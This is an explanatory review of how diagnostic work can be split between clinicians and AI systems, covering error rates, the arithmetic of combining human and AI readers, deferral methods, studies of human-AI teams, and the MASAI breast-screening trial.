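# Clinicians and AI in diagnosis: what AI can take over and what clinicians add

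## What is diagnosis, and where can AI enter it?

Medical diagnosis means finding out which health problem explains a patient's symptoms. The clinicians who do this are mostly doctors, but in some countries they include clinical officers and community health workers. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does parts of this work too. Some AI systems read X-rays and scans, while others, large language models (LLMs), read a written case and answer with diagnoses, questions or advice. Doctors' associations, investors and researchers disagree about how clinicians and AI should divide the work, and the right division may differ from one step of diagnosis to the next.

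### One patient with chest pain

*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, describes diagnosis as a loop. The clinician gathers information, interprets it, and forms a working diagnosis, then repeats these steps until the explanation is good enough to choose the next step well, even if some doubt remains.

Suppose a man of 58 comes to an emergency department with chest pain that began an hour ago. Chest pain accounts for roughly 8–10% of adult emergency admissions, according to *SIRM/SIC consensus document on the management of patients with acute chest pain* (Esposito, Faletti and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the Italian cardiology and radiology societies. Only about 5% of these patients have acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or another sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The others have anything from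 a minor complaint to a torn artery, and about 15% never get a diagnosis.

The clinician starts with the history. She asks what the pain feels like, where it spreads, how long it has lasted, and what makes it better or worse. Pressure, tightness or burning suggests that the pain comes from the heart, especially if it reaches the arm or jaw. The heart is a less likely source if the pain is fleeting or sharpens with each breath. She also asks about smoking, diabetes and heart disease in the family, and looks up any earlier heart tests.

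Then she examines him. Fever would suggest an infection. A difference in blood pressure between one limb and another would suggest aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. A rubbing sound over the heart would suggest inflammation of the sac around it.

The clinician then turns to tests. *How to Approach Patients with Acute Chest Pain* (Inoue and Minamino, 2024) advises recording the heart's electrical activity with an electrocardiogram (ECG) within ten minutes of arrival. If the ECG shows one clear pattern, the man goes straight to a procedure that reopens the artery. A normal ECG does not rule out a heart attack, because more than a third of patients with a common type may have no ECG changes. So the clinician also measures troponin, a protein that leaks from injured heart muscle, and measures it again an hour or two later. A chest X-ray and an ultrasound of the heart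 can point to other causes. If ECG and troponin are normal and his risk is not high, a CT scan of the coronary arteries can rule out a serious narrowing.

Each of these results needs interpretation. The newest troponin tests miss fewer heart attacks than older ones but raise more false alarms. This is a trade-off between sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom a test or reader identifies, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom a test or reader correctly clears.

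If 50 of 1,000 people with chest pain have acute coronary syndrome, a hypothetical test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will detect 45 of them and miss 5. It will be negative in 855 of the other 950 people and falsely positive in 95. A positive result is therefore correct in 45 of 140 cases, or about one in three. If half of the 1,000 people had the syndrome, a positive result from the same test would be correct nine times in ten.

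This is why the National Academies want clinicians to read each result together with the history, the examination and how likely the disease was before the test. Clinicians have mistaken a false-positive HIV test in a low-risk patient for proof of infection. The same arithmetic applies to AI. Many image-reading systems produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as a finding. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

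While the results come in, the clinician keeps a list of possible causes, called the differential diagnosis. For this man, it must include acute coronary syndrome, aortic dissection, pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) and inflammation of the heart muscle that resembles a heart attack. She narrows the list, then checks whether the most likely cause explains all the findings and fits this patient. That check matters most before a risky procedure. She tells him what she thinks he has and how sure she is. If he does not respond to treatment as expected, she uses that information to revise the diagnosis.

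### How often diagnosis fails, and at which step

The most widely used definition of diagnostic error, from the same 2015 report, covers the failure to reach an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's problem or to communicate that explanation to the patient. Estimates of how often these errors happen depend heavily on how researchers count them. Newman-Toker (2025), in *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?*, compares recent figures of 7.2% of hospital inpatients, 5.2% of emergency patients and 6.3% of primary care patients. The inpatient figure comes from a single hospital in Boston and includes only errors that did harm.

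Other estimates are higher. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 347 patients in five Swiss hospitals and found an error in 15%. Most of those patients suffered some harm. The Swiss team used a broader definition that included missed opportunities in cases where nobody ever reached a final diagnosis. The OECD's *The economics of diagnostic safety* also puts the error rate at up to 15%, for diagnoses in general. Record reviews probably miss many errors. At two hospitals, researchers who followed emergency patients over time, partly by telephone, found diagnostic adverse events at 18 times the rate found by a chart review. A fair working estimate is that between one patient in twenty and one in seven experiences a diagnostic error, though the true rate is more likely to be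 above that range than below it.

Error rates vary widely around the average, depending on the disease. Newman-Toker reports that clinicians miss only 1–2% of heart attacks, and he credits new tests, fixed chest-pain protocols and financial incentives. Inoue and Minamino put missed acute coronary syndrome above 2%, which falls short of a goal of under 1%. In emergency departments, clinicians misdiagnose stroke about 11 times as often as heart attack.

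Errors can also be divided into errors of perception, where the reader does not see an abnormality that is visible on the image, and errors of reasoning, where the reader sees it but draws the wrong conclusion. According to *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology*, perception accounts for about 60–80% of reporting errors in radiology and reasoning for 20–40%. *Errors in Radiology* (Pesapane, Gnocchi and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which two radiologists reviewed 656 examinations with delayed diagnoses and found 1,269 errors. Of these, 42% were simple misses and 22% were due to "satisfaction of search", where the reader finds one abnormality and overlooks another. Radiologists can also miss one thing while searching for another. When experimenters put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of a typical lung nodule, into a chest scan, 83% of 24 radiologists searching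 for nodules did not notice it.

Missing information causes errors. A radiologist who does not know that a patient has had chest radiotherapy may misread the scarring it leaves in the lung. But the history can also mislead radiologists by creating expectations about what the images will show. Pesapane and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the images before reading the history.

The mix of causes is different on hospital wards. Among patients with an error in the Swiss study, clinicians failed or were slow to consider the right diagnosis in 77%, to order a needed test in 60%, and to follow up an important examination finding in 58%. The percentages overlap because a typical error had six or seven contributing causes.

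One of the Swiss cases began with a bowel complaint. The patient had a history of extensive blood clots, and the team paused the clot-preventing drug for a procedure. Three days later the patient felt sharp chest pain when breathing in, and their oxygen level fell. The team suspected pneumonia, saw nothing on the chest X-ray, and waited. Later that day the patient collapsed, and a CT scan showed clots in both lungs. The team had read the images correctly but had given too little weight to two decisive facts already in the record, the old clots and the paused drug.

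An AI that read the record might have helped this patient, but even a perfect reading of the X-ray would not have. But reviewers can count only what somebody wrote down. The chart has no trace of a question that no clinician asked or a sign that nobody looked for, so software that works from the chart misses them too.

### Two kinds of AI and the jobs they can do

Image-reading AI usually uses neural networks, programs that learn from many example images which patterns go with which finding. Such a system may outline a tumour, mark a fracture or score the chance of cancer, generally without showing how it reached its result. Knowable Magazine reports that by early 2026 radiology accounted for about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared.

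LLMs are trained on text. They can use a history, test results and a clinician's notes to generate a differential diagnosis and prompt for missing information. Many recent ones also accept images, so they are no longer sharply distinct from image readers. The distinction still matters when interpreting the evidence, because researchers have mostly tested image readers on scans and LLMs on written cases.

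Either kind can have a small role or a large one. In the smallest role, the AI sorts incoming cases by urgency, so that a scan with a probable lung clot reaches the radiologist before twenty routine ones. As long as the radiologist reads them all, a sorting mistake delays a reading but doesn't prevent it. Sorting is a much larger role when the AI's score determines how many people look at an image, or whether anyone does.

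An AI can also mark findings while a clinician reads an image, for instance by drawing a box around a suspicious spot on a mammogram or a growth in the live video of a colonoscopy. The clinician sees the image and the mark together and may ignore the mark.

Some screening programmes use double reading, in which two readers independently examine the same image. Pesapane and colleagues cite a British hospital where double reading of mammograms found more cancers than single reading. An AI can serve as the second reader. When the readers disagree, a further human review, known as arbitration, decides whether to recall the patient for more tests.

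For a second opinion on the whole plan, a clinician with a patient like the man of 58 could give an LLM the history and results and ask what else might explain them, or which test to order next. This is a form of decision support, software that advises clinicians but leaves the final decision to them. Some decision support systems send alerts without a request from the clinician. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, gives the example of a system that monitors hospital records for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians who worked with it saw its role as a supporting one.

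Finally, an AI can decide alone, and its answer takes effect without a clinician's review. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reported in August that such autonomous care was about to begin in Utah, with little regulation. Researchers use "AI alone" more loosely to mean that the AI's answer is scored without any clinician changing it. Most of these scores come from written or simulated cases in which no patient's care was at stake.

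The value of a given accuracy depends on the AI's role. In any role, an AI with 90% sensitivity misses one in ten patients who have the disease. A clinician may catch the miss if the AI only marks findings, because the clinician is looking at the same image, but nobody checks the image if the AI decides alone.

### The common view and its critics

Most medical bodies broadly agree that AI is good at recognising patterns in large volumes of data and offering a second opinion, while clinicians contribute context, judgement about the whole patient, and a relationship of trust. The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to emphasise AI's assisting role. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) gives the fullest version of this view. It assigns pattern-finding and information to AI, while physicians weigh evidence, uncertainty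 and competing risks in light of each patient's goals. The American College of Physicians (ACP) recommended in 2024 that AI have only a supportive role in clinical decisions, and in its 2026 ethics paper it again asked that the use of AI preserve physician judgement. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (2026), the cardiologist Eric Topol argues that AI already reads images more accurately and could give doctors back time with patients by taking over clerical work.

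Physicians' current use of AI fits this view. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a March 2026 AMA survey in which 39% of physicians who use AI had it summarise research or standards of care, while only 17% used it to help with diagnosis.

The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz gave Knowable Magazine the usual argument for pairing clinicians with AI, which is that people and machines make different mistakes. In his example, if an AI detects 95% of the nodules on chest scans and radiologists detect 90%, the radiologists will still find some of the 5% that the AI missed. This is plausible, but the pair will not necessarily do better than the AI alone, because the radiologist must also recognise which of the AI's answers to overrule.

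In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (August 2026), former White House health adviser Emanuel, technology investor Khosla and two co-authors argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: questioning patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by the guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect AI alone to surpass both physicians and physician-AI teams, because a clinician who overrules a more accurate AI will often be wrong. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians from epocrates, points out that nearly all the underlying data come from written cases and simulations, and that two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. It also notes that newer models have replaced those studied, so the results may understate what AI can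 do now.

The critics make an exception only for radiology, where they accept that AI and physicians still do best together. This is nearly the reverse of the medical bodies' more common view that AI should handle pattern recognition and doctors should do the reasoning. Emanuel and colleagues would give the reasoning to AI but keep doctors reading scans alongside it.

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as who should be responsible for a decision, and accuracy trials can't settle that. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. The question is fair, but chest pain is the example that most favours clinicians. Someone whose stroke begins with dizziness might answer differently, because they are about 14 times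 as likely to be misdiagnosed as someone whose stroke begins with weakness.

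## When does pairing a clinician with an AI beat the better of the two?

Clinicians often do better with an AI than without one, but that is a weak reason to pair them if the AI alone would do better still. Complementarity, in which clinician and AI together do better than either does alone, is harder to achieve. It requires the two to make their mistakes on different patients, as Langlotz expects of people and machines. It also requires a way to pick the right answer often enough when they disagree.

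### Mistakes on different patients

Suppose a clinician and an AI each read scans with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. Either reader alone will find 80 of the 100 ill patients and raise false alarms for 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to miss a patient the clinician missed than any other ill patient.

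If the hospital acts on an alarm from either reader, the AI finds 16 of the 20 ill patients the clinician missed, which raises sensitivity to 96%. But the hospital also acts on false alarms from either reader. The clinician clears 810 healthy patients and the AI clears 90% of those, or 729, so specificity drops to 81%. If the hospital acts only when both readers raise the alarm, specificity rises to 99%, but sensitivity falls to 64% because an ill patient goes undetected if either reader misses the illness.

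| How the hospital decides | Ill patients found (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| One reader alone | 80 | 90 |
| Act on either alarm | 96 | 171 |
| Act only on two alarms | 64 | 9 |
| Toss a coin when the readers disagree | 80 | 90 |
| Ask a third, equally good reader when they disagree | 90 | 25 |
| Ask a perfect judge when they disagree | 96 | 9 |

Acting when either the clinician or the AI flags disease catches more cases but raises more false alarms, and acting only when both flag it does the reverse. A single reader, whether clinician or AI, can make a similar trade-off by changing the threshold for flagging a case. The pair clearly beats one reader only if there is a good way to settle their disagreements. If a coin toss settled them, two equally accurate readers would on average do no better than one, with twice the effort.

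These results assume that the two readers' errors are independent, so they miss only 4 ill patients in common, and acting on either alarm finds 96. If they miss 12 in common, acting on either alarm finds 88. If they miss the same 20 patients and raise the same 90 false alarms, they never disagree, and every row of the table becomes 80 patients found and 90 false alarms. Real readers fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap, partly because a faint tumour is hard for any reader to detect.

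### Settling the disagreements

Suppose a clinician and an AI each diagnose the same 100 cases. Both are right in 60, only the clinician is right in 10, only the AI is right in 20, and neither is right in 10. Alone, the clinician scores 70% and the AI 80%. If the team always chose the correct diagnosis when only one of them was right, it would score 90%.

Suppose that, in 100 cases, an AI is right in 80, a clinician is right in 70, and both are right in 60. Exactly one of them is then right in 30 cases. To beat the AI alone, the team must choose the correct diagnosis in more than 20 of those 30 cases, or more than two thirds. If the clinician chooses correctly in half of them, the team gets 75 cases right, which is better than the clinician alone but worse than the AI alone. In general, the share the team must exceed is the number of cases where only the AI is right, divided by the number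 where exactly one of them is right.

This bar rises as AI improves. Suppose a newer model also solves 8 of the 10 cases that only the clinician had solved. The AI now scores 88% and is right in 20 of the 22 remaining disagreements. The team must settle more than 91% of these correctly to beat the AI alone, and even settling all of them correctly would gain only two cases.

The judge can be someone other than the clinician who gave the first answer. In breast screening, for example, another reader often arbitrates. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a simple version of this in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. A human and a machine decide independently, their answer stands if they agree, and a second human breaks the tie if they don't. The final answer is right whenever at least two of the three are right. If each human is right with probability *h* and the machine with probability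 *m*, and their errors are independent, the accuracy is *h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*m*.

When two humans and a machine settle a yes-or-no diagnosis by majority vote, the result depends on how accurate each of them is. If their errors are independent, two humans at 70% accuracy and a machine at 80% reach 82.6% together, slightly better than the machine alone. With a machine at 90%, they reach 86.8%, which is worse than the machine alone. The break-even point is a machine with about 84.5% accuracy. Above that, the humans overturn more of the machine's right answers than its wrong ones.

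Berger and colleagues tested the method on six existing sets of human and machine decisions, two about skin cancer and the others about deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. It was more accurate than a majority vote of three humans in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28–44% fewer human decisions. The largest gain was on close-up skin images taken through a dermatoscope. But the method never beat the machine alone. The machines were more accurate than the average human in every set, and the humans and machines made too many of the same errors for the tie-breaker to make up the difference. A hospital that insists on a human's approval for every decision therefore has good reason to use this method, though not to expect greater accuracy than the AI alone.

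### A test on 920 chest X-rays

Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, checked both requirements on 920 patients from one emergency department in Türkiye. Each patient had a chest X-ray and, within four hours, a CT scan, which shows far more. A commercial AI system, hChestXR version 1, and an emergency physician with ten years' experience each checked every X-ray for eight findings, including fluid around the lung, rib fractures and pneumothorax (air that has leaked around the lung). Each worked without access to the other's answers. The study used radiologists' reports on the CT scans as the truth for the resulting 7,360 judgements.

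| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 62.0% | 92.5% | 87.4% |
| AI alone | 73.0% | 97.0% | 93.0% |
| Either alarm | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Both alarms | 45.0% | 99.5% | 90.4% |

The two readers' errors overlapped about as little as they would by chance. If the errors had been fully independent, flagging every X-ray that either reader flagged would have had a sensitivity of 89.7%, almost exactly the observed figure. This is surprising, because small abnormalities should be hard for both readers to detect, and it may not hold elsewhere. The overall figure also obscures shared weaknesses. Both readers missed the same 22% of nodules and masses, so one may still be present when they agree that an X-ray is clear.

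Even with such different errors, neither simple rule matched the AI's overall accuracy. Compared with the AI alone, acting on either alarm found 210 more abnormalities but added 434 false alarms. That could still be worthwhile, since a missed pneumothorax is usually worse than an unnecessary second look. But the AI might have achieved a similar trade-off alone with a lower cut-off. Damar and Yaman could not test this because the system did not provide scores below the manufacturer's threshold.

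The study's counts also allow the two-thirds calculation to be repeated with real data. The two readers gave different answers in 1,142 judgements, and the AI was right in 779 of them, or 68%. To beat the AI, a judge choosing between the two answers would have to pick the right one more than 68% of the time. A perfect judge would raise accuracy from 93% to about 98%.

Whether to trust the AI or the physician depends on the finding. When only one of them reported a pneumothorax, the AI was right 31 times out of 33 and the physician 5 times out of 28. They were closer on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, where the physician found 38 cases that the AI missed and the AI found 42 that the physician missed. A rule for combining their readings could therefore do better if it took the type of finding into account.

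The study had only one physician, who saw no history, examination or earlier images, so it left out most of what clinicians are supposed to contribute and may understate the benefit of pairing. It may also overstate that benefit, because the combined results were calculated from separate readings, and people who see an AI's answer may change their own.

### Pooling diagnoses by formula

Agreement between two readers is more informative when they diagnose a written case than when they decide whether a finding is present on an X-ray. The case could be any of thousands of diseases, so two readers who are both wrong will seldom pick the same one. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* to combine diagnoses from physicians and LLMs without asking any of them to judge another's answer.

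The researchers took 2,133 written patient cases (vignettes) from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where clinicians practise diagnosis. Physicians had already submitted 40,762 answers, mostly from doctors still in training. The researchers gave the same cases to five LLMs (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B) and asked each to list its five most likely diagnoses in order.

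To combine the lists, a program first matched every answer to a standard medical vocabulary, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" counted as the same disease. It then gave each diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. It multiplied the points by a weight for the list's source, added them up across all lists, and ranked the diagnoses by total. Suppose a physician lists a lung clot and then pneumonia, while an LLM lists a heart attack and then a lung clot. With equal weights, the lung clot gets 1.5 points, the heart attack 1 and pneumonia 0.5.

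The researchers used one fifth of the cases to set the weights and the rest to measure accuracy. A source gained weight for being right, and more if the others were wrong. Each LLM had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had solved only a few cases.

Four of the five LLMs were more accurate than the average physician, and the five LLMs pooled together outperformed 85% of physicians. Yet adding a single physician's list of diagnoses improved every LLM, though it helped the best one least, because physicians and LLMs made different errors. Depending on the model, the LLM left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34–54% of cases, and an individual physician had it in 30–38% of those. Physicians left it off in 49% of cases, and the LLMs had it in 31–51% of those. The pooled answers of five physicians included 55–65% of the correct diagnoses that an LLM had missed. The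 LLMs resembled one another more than they resembled physicians, especially when they were wrong, so adding a physician to an LLM helps more than the physician's accuracy ranking would suggest.

This is the clearest evidence here that a pair can diagnose better than the better of the two alone, but the result depends on the models having missed so many diagnoses. All five models date from 2023 or early 2024. The platform's editors also chose cases partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in ordinary practice.

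In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), physicians had much less to add to a newer model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025 and since overtaken, named the right disease in 36 of 40 written cases (90%). Fifteen senior orthopaedic physicians averaged 58.7% alone and 83.3% after seeing the model's suggestions, still below the model's own score. The model solved every case that most of the senior physicians, or most of a less experienced group, solved unaided, so a majority vote of either group could not have corrected any of its errors.

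Forty cases is a small sample, and rare diseases especially favour a system with a vast memory. One case shows how a team can reach the right diagnosis when neither the clinicians nor the AI had it at first. The patient had asphyxiating thoracic dystrophy, a rare disorder of the chest and skeleton. The AI's leading diagnosis was wrong, but the correct one was among its five alternatives, and most of the senior physicians chose it after reading the list.

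### Sending each case to the better reader

Another approach is to decide in advance whether the AI or the clinician should handle a case, so there is no disagreement to settle. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) built an early system of this kind, CoDoC, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It works on top of an existing image-reading AI and does not use the image itself. For a set of past cases, it needs only the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis.

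CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinician are right at each score the AI gives. Usually, the AI then decides when its score is very low or very high, and cases in between go to a clinician (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). The user can set how much a missed disease counts relative to a false alarm. Because screening data contain few cancers, CoDoC also smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Otherwise, a handful of cases could determine where the boundaries fall.

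CoDoC's developers tested it on stored mammograms from 25,856 British women. At one setting, CoDoC with a single human reader had a specificity of 96.5%, compared with 93.9% for the AI alone and 92.8% for the reader alone, and its sensitivity was about the same as both. In another scenario, CoDoC sent uncertain cases to the usual two readers and an arbitrator. Compared with sending them every case, this produced 25% fewer false positives, missed no more cancers and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%.

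These gains did not extend to every AI. When Dvijotham and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, it reduced false positives with three of five commercial systems. They showed that no rule based on the AI's score could have helped significantly with the other two. Routing works only if the score indicates where the clinician is likely to do better. If the AI is wrong but its score indicates high confidence, the case stays with the AI when it should go to the clinician. The tests also used old readings by clinicians who saw a normal mix of scans, and clinicians who receive only the doubtful ones might perform differently.

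Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, made a broader case for separate roles in a 2025 editorial. They argued that radiologists do not know when to trust an AI's advice, and that some ignore it while others show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. They proposed giving AI and radiologists "complementary yet separate responsibilities" instead of merging their efforts, according to an excerpt in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

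*Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes three ways to divide work between AI and radiologists. The AI can go first, for instance by preparing the patient's background from the record before the radiologist reads the scan. The radiologist can go first and leave the AI to draft the report and suggest follow-up. Or the department can divide the cases, so that the AI clears normal scans alone and radiologists read the abnormal ones. A department might switch between these, with the AI going first on overnight X-rays and the radiologist going first when teaching.

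With separate roles, the radiologist doesn't have to judge the AI's answer, but this also removes a check. If the AI leaves an old blood clot out of its summary, a radiologist who relies on that summary won't know to look for a new one. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how good the AI is at the particular task. Rajpurkar and Topol propose separate roles in their editorial but don't test them, and they call for pilot programmes to do so.

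### Human-AI teams across many fields

Studies of single tasks can't establish how often teams succeed in general, so *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that tested humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023 and covered many fields besides medicine. To make their results comparable, the paper expressed differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary within a group.

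On average, the teams beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of the better partner working alone. They beat the better partner by 0.46 when that partner was the human, but fell 0.54 short when it was the AI.

In one set of experiments in the analysis, people used the same interface for two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate at both. They classified birds with 81% accuracy on their own and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with only 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

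Another, simpler reason is that the human had the final say in more than 95% of the teams. A human who is better than the AI can match the better partner just by ignoring the advice, and does better still by accepting the right corrections. If the AI is better, the human has to defer to it most of the time just to match it. So the experiments support pairing clinicians with AI on tasks where clinicians are still ahead, but count against giving clinicians a routine veto where the AI is clearly ahead.

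Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their analysis for generative AI, such as LLMs, in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026). They used AI agents to search for and read the studies, and drew on 420 papers that hardly overlapped with the earlier set. Teams again beat humans alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better partner, by 0.35, or 0.20 without the outliers. Only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone, so the shortfall rests on much less evidence than the gain.

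Little of this evidence comes from medicine. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of clinicians working with LLMs and found ten eligible ones up to June 2025. Its estimate for diagnostic accuracy came from just two studies and was too imprecise to show whether the LLM helped or harmed. In the studies that also tested the AI alone, clinician and AI together did not always beat it.

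In the 2026 update, teams did better when humans and AI handled different parts of the task, which fits Rajpurkar and Topol's proposal. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had tried a fixed division of this kind, too few for a firm result. The newer link is statistically significant, but it comes from comparing different experiments, and those that divided the work may also have had easier tasks or more skilled participants. Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments that vary the division of labour.

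## How much image reading can AI take over, and how much time does that free?

Breast screening offers the best evidence on how much reading an AI can take over. Screening programmes collect large numbers of mammograms (X-rays of the breast), nearly all from healthy women, and within a few years they learn which women had cancer. Most European programmes also use double reading, so an AI can replace one reader while a person still sees every image.

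### Why two people read each mammogram

When the two readers of a mammogram disagree, the case goes to arbitration or a consensus meeting, where usually two readers decide together. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites an estimate that the second reader adds 0.44 detected cancers per 1,000 women, or one extra cancer for roughly every 2,300 extra readings.

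Both readers still miss some cancers. Those diagnosed before the next screening round are called interval cancers, and they generally have a worse outlook than cancers found at screening. When radiologists look again at the last mammogram before the diagnosis, they see highly suspicious signs in about 20–30% of cases. The interval cancer rate is a better measure of a screening method than the number of cancers it detects, because a method can also detect more cancers by picking up growths that would never have done harm.

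Many countries also lack the staff for double reading. The UK has a 30% shortfall of clinical radiologists, and Warren, Venton and colleagues expect it to reach 40% by 2028 (*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 2026).

### How the MASAI trial divided the mammograms

The largest randomised test of AI in breast screening is the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary double reading or reading with AI support.

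In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara 1.7.0 first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Only 7.2% scored 10.

The radiologists saw the score before they read the image. If it was 8 or higher, the AI also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were supposed to turn on the marks only after a first look without them. A flag identified roughly the riskiest 1% of mammograms, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In both groups, radiologists could take any difficult case to a consensus meeting. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

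*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the interval cancers after two years of follow-up.

| | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
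| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group made 44% fewer readings, almost entirely because more than 90% of mammograms were read by one radiologist instead of two. They also found 29% more cancers, with about as many false alarms.

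Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, the AI gave 490 mammograms the special flag. The radiologists used their own judgment and recalled only 189 of these women (39%), and 136 had cancer. Those cancers were more than half of all the cancers found in the AI group. The 30,464 mammograms with the lowest scores, 1 to 7, yielded six cancers, or about one for every 5,000 readings.

Lång and colleagues let radiologists see the AI's scores, expecting a high score to make them look harder and a low one to discourage needless recalls. Rajpurkar and Topol recommend the opposite, keeping the roles of AI and radiologists separate. Showing the scores did not produce more false alarms in the trial, but Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on the AI too much over time.

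### What a non-inferiority trial can show

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers set in advance, whereas most trials test whether the new method is better. In MASAI, the margin was 20% more interval cancers, or about 35 extra cases per 100,000 women. The researchers considered the savings in reading work when they chose it, so it reflects a judgement about how much possible harm those savings could justify.

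Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the trial had only 175 of them (82 with AI and 93 without), so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well, runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The upper end is below the 20% limit, so the method passed. In absolute terms, the range is from 70 fewer cases per 100,000 women to 28 more, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

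So MASAI's results make a large increase in interval cancers unlikely, but they do not establish a decrease. A slightly worse method can pass a non-inferiority test if the trial is big enough. Lund University's press release on the final results, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, has the subtitle "Fewer missed cancer cases". That is true of the women in the trial, but the statistics do not support it as a prediction for other women.

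The increase in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is statistically significant, but most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening, not from having fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the number of interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, and finding them earlier may make treatment easier. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment.

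The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to grow into surrounding tissue, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never do. None of the increase came from the lowest-grade in situ type, which is the least likely to progress. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, so overdiagnosis remains possible. Later screening rounds should help settle the question, since detecting cancers early should leave fewer to find later.

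MASAI tested the score, the marks and the reduced number of readers together, so it cannot show how much each contributed, or whether two radiologists with the AI would have found even more cancers. It also did not test the AI alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez adds that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

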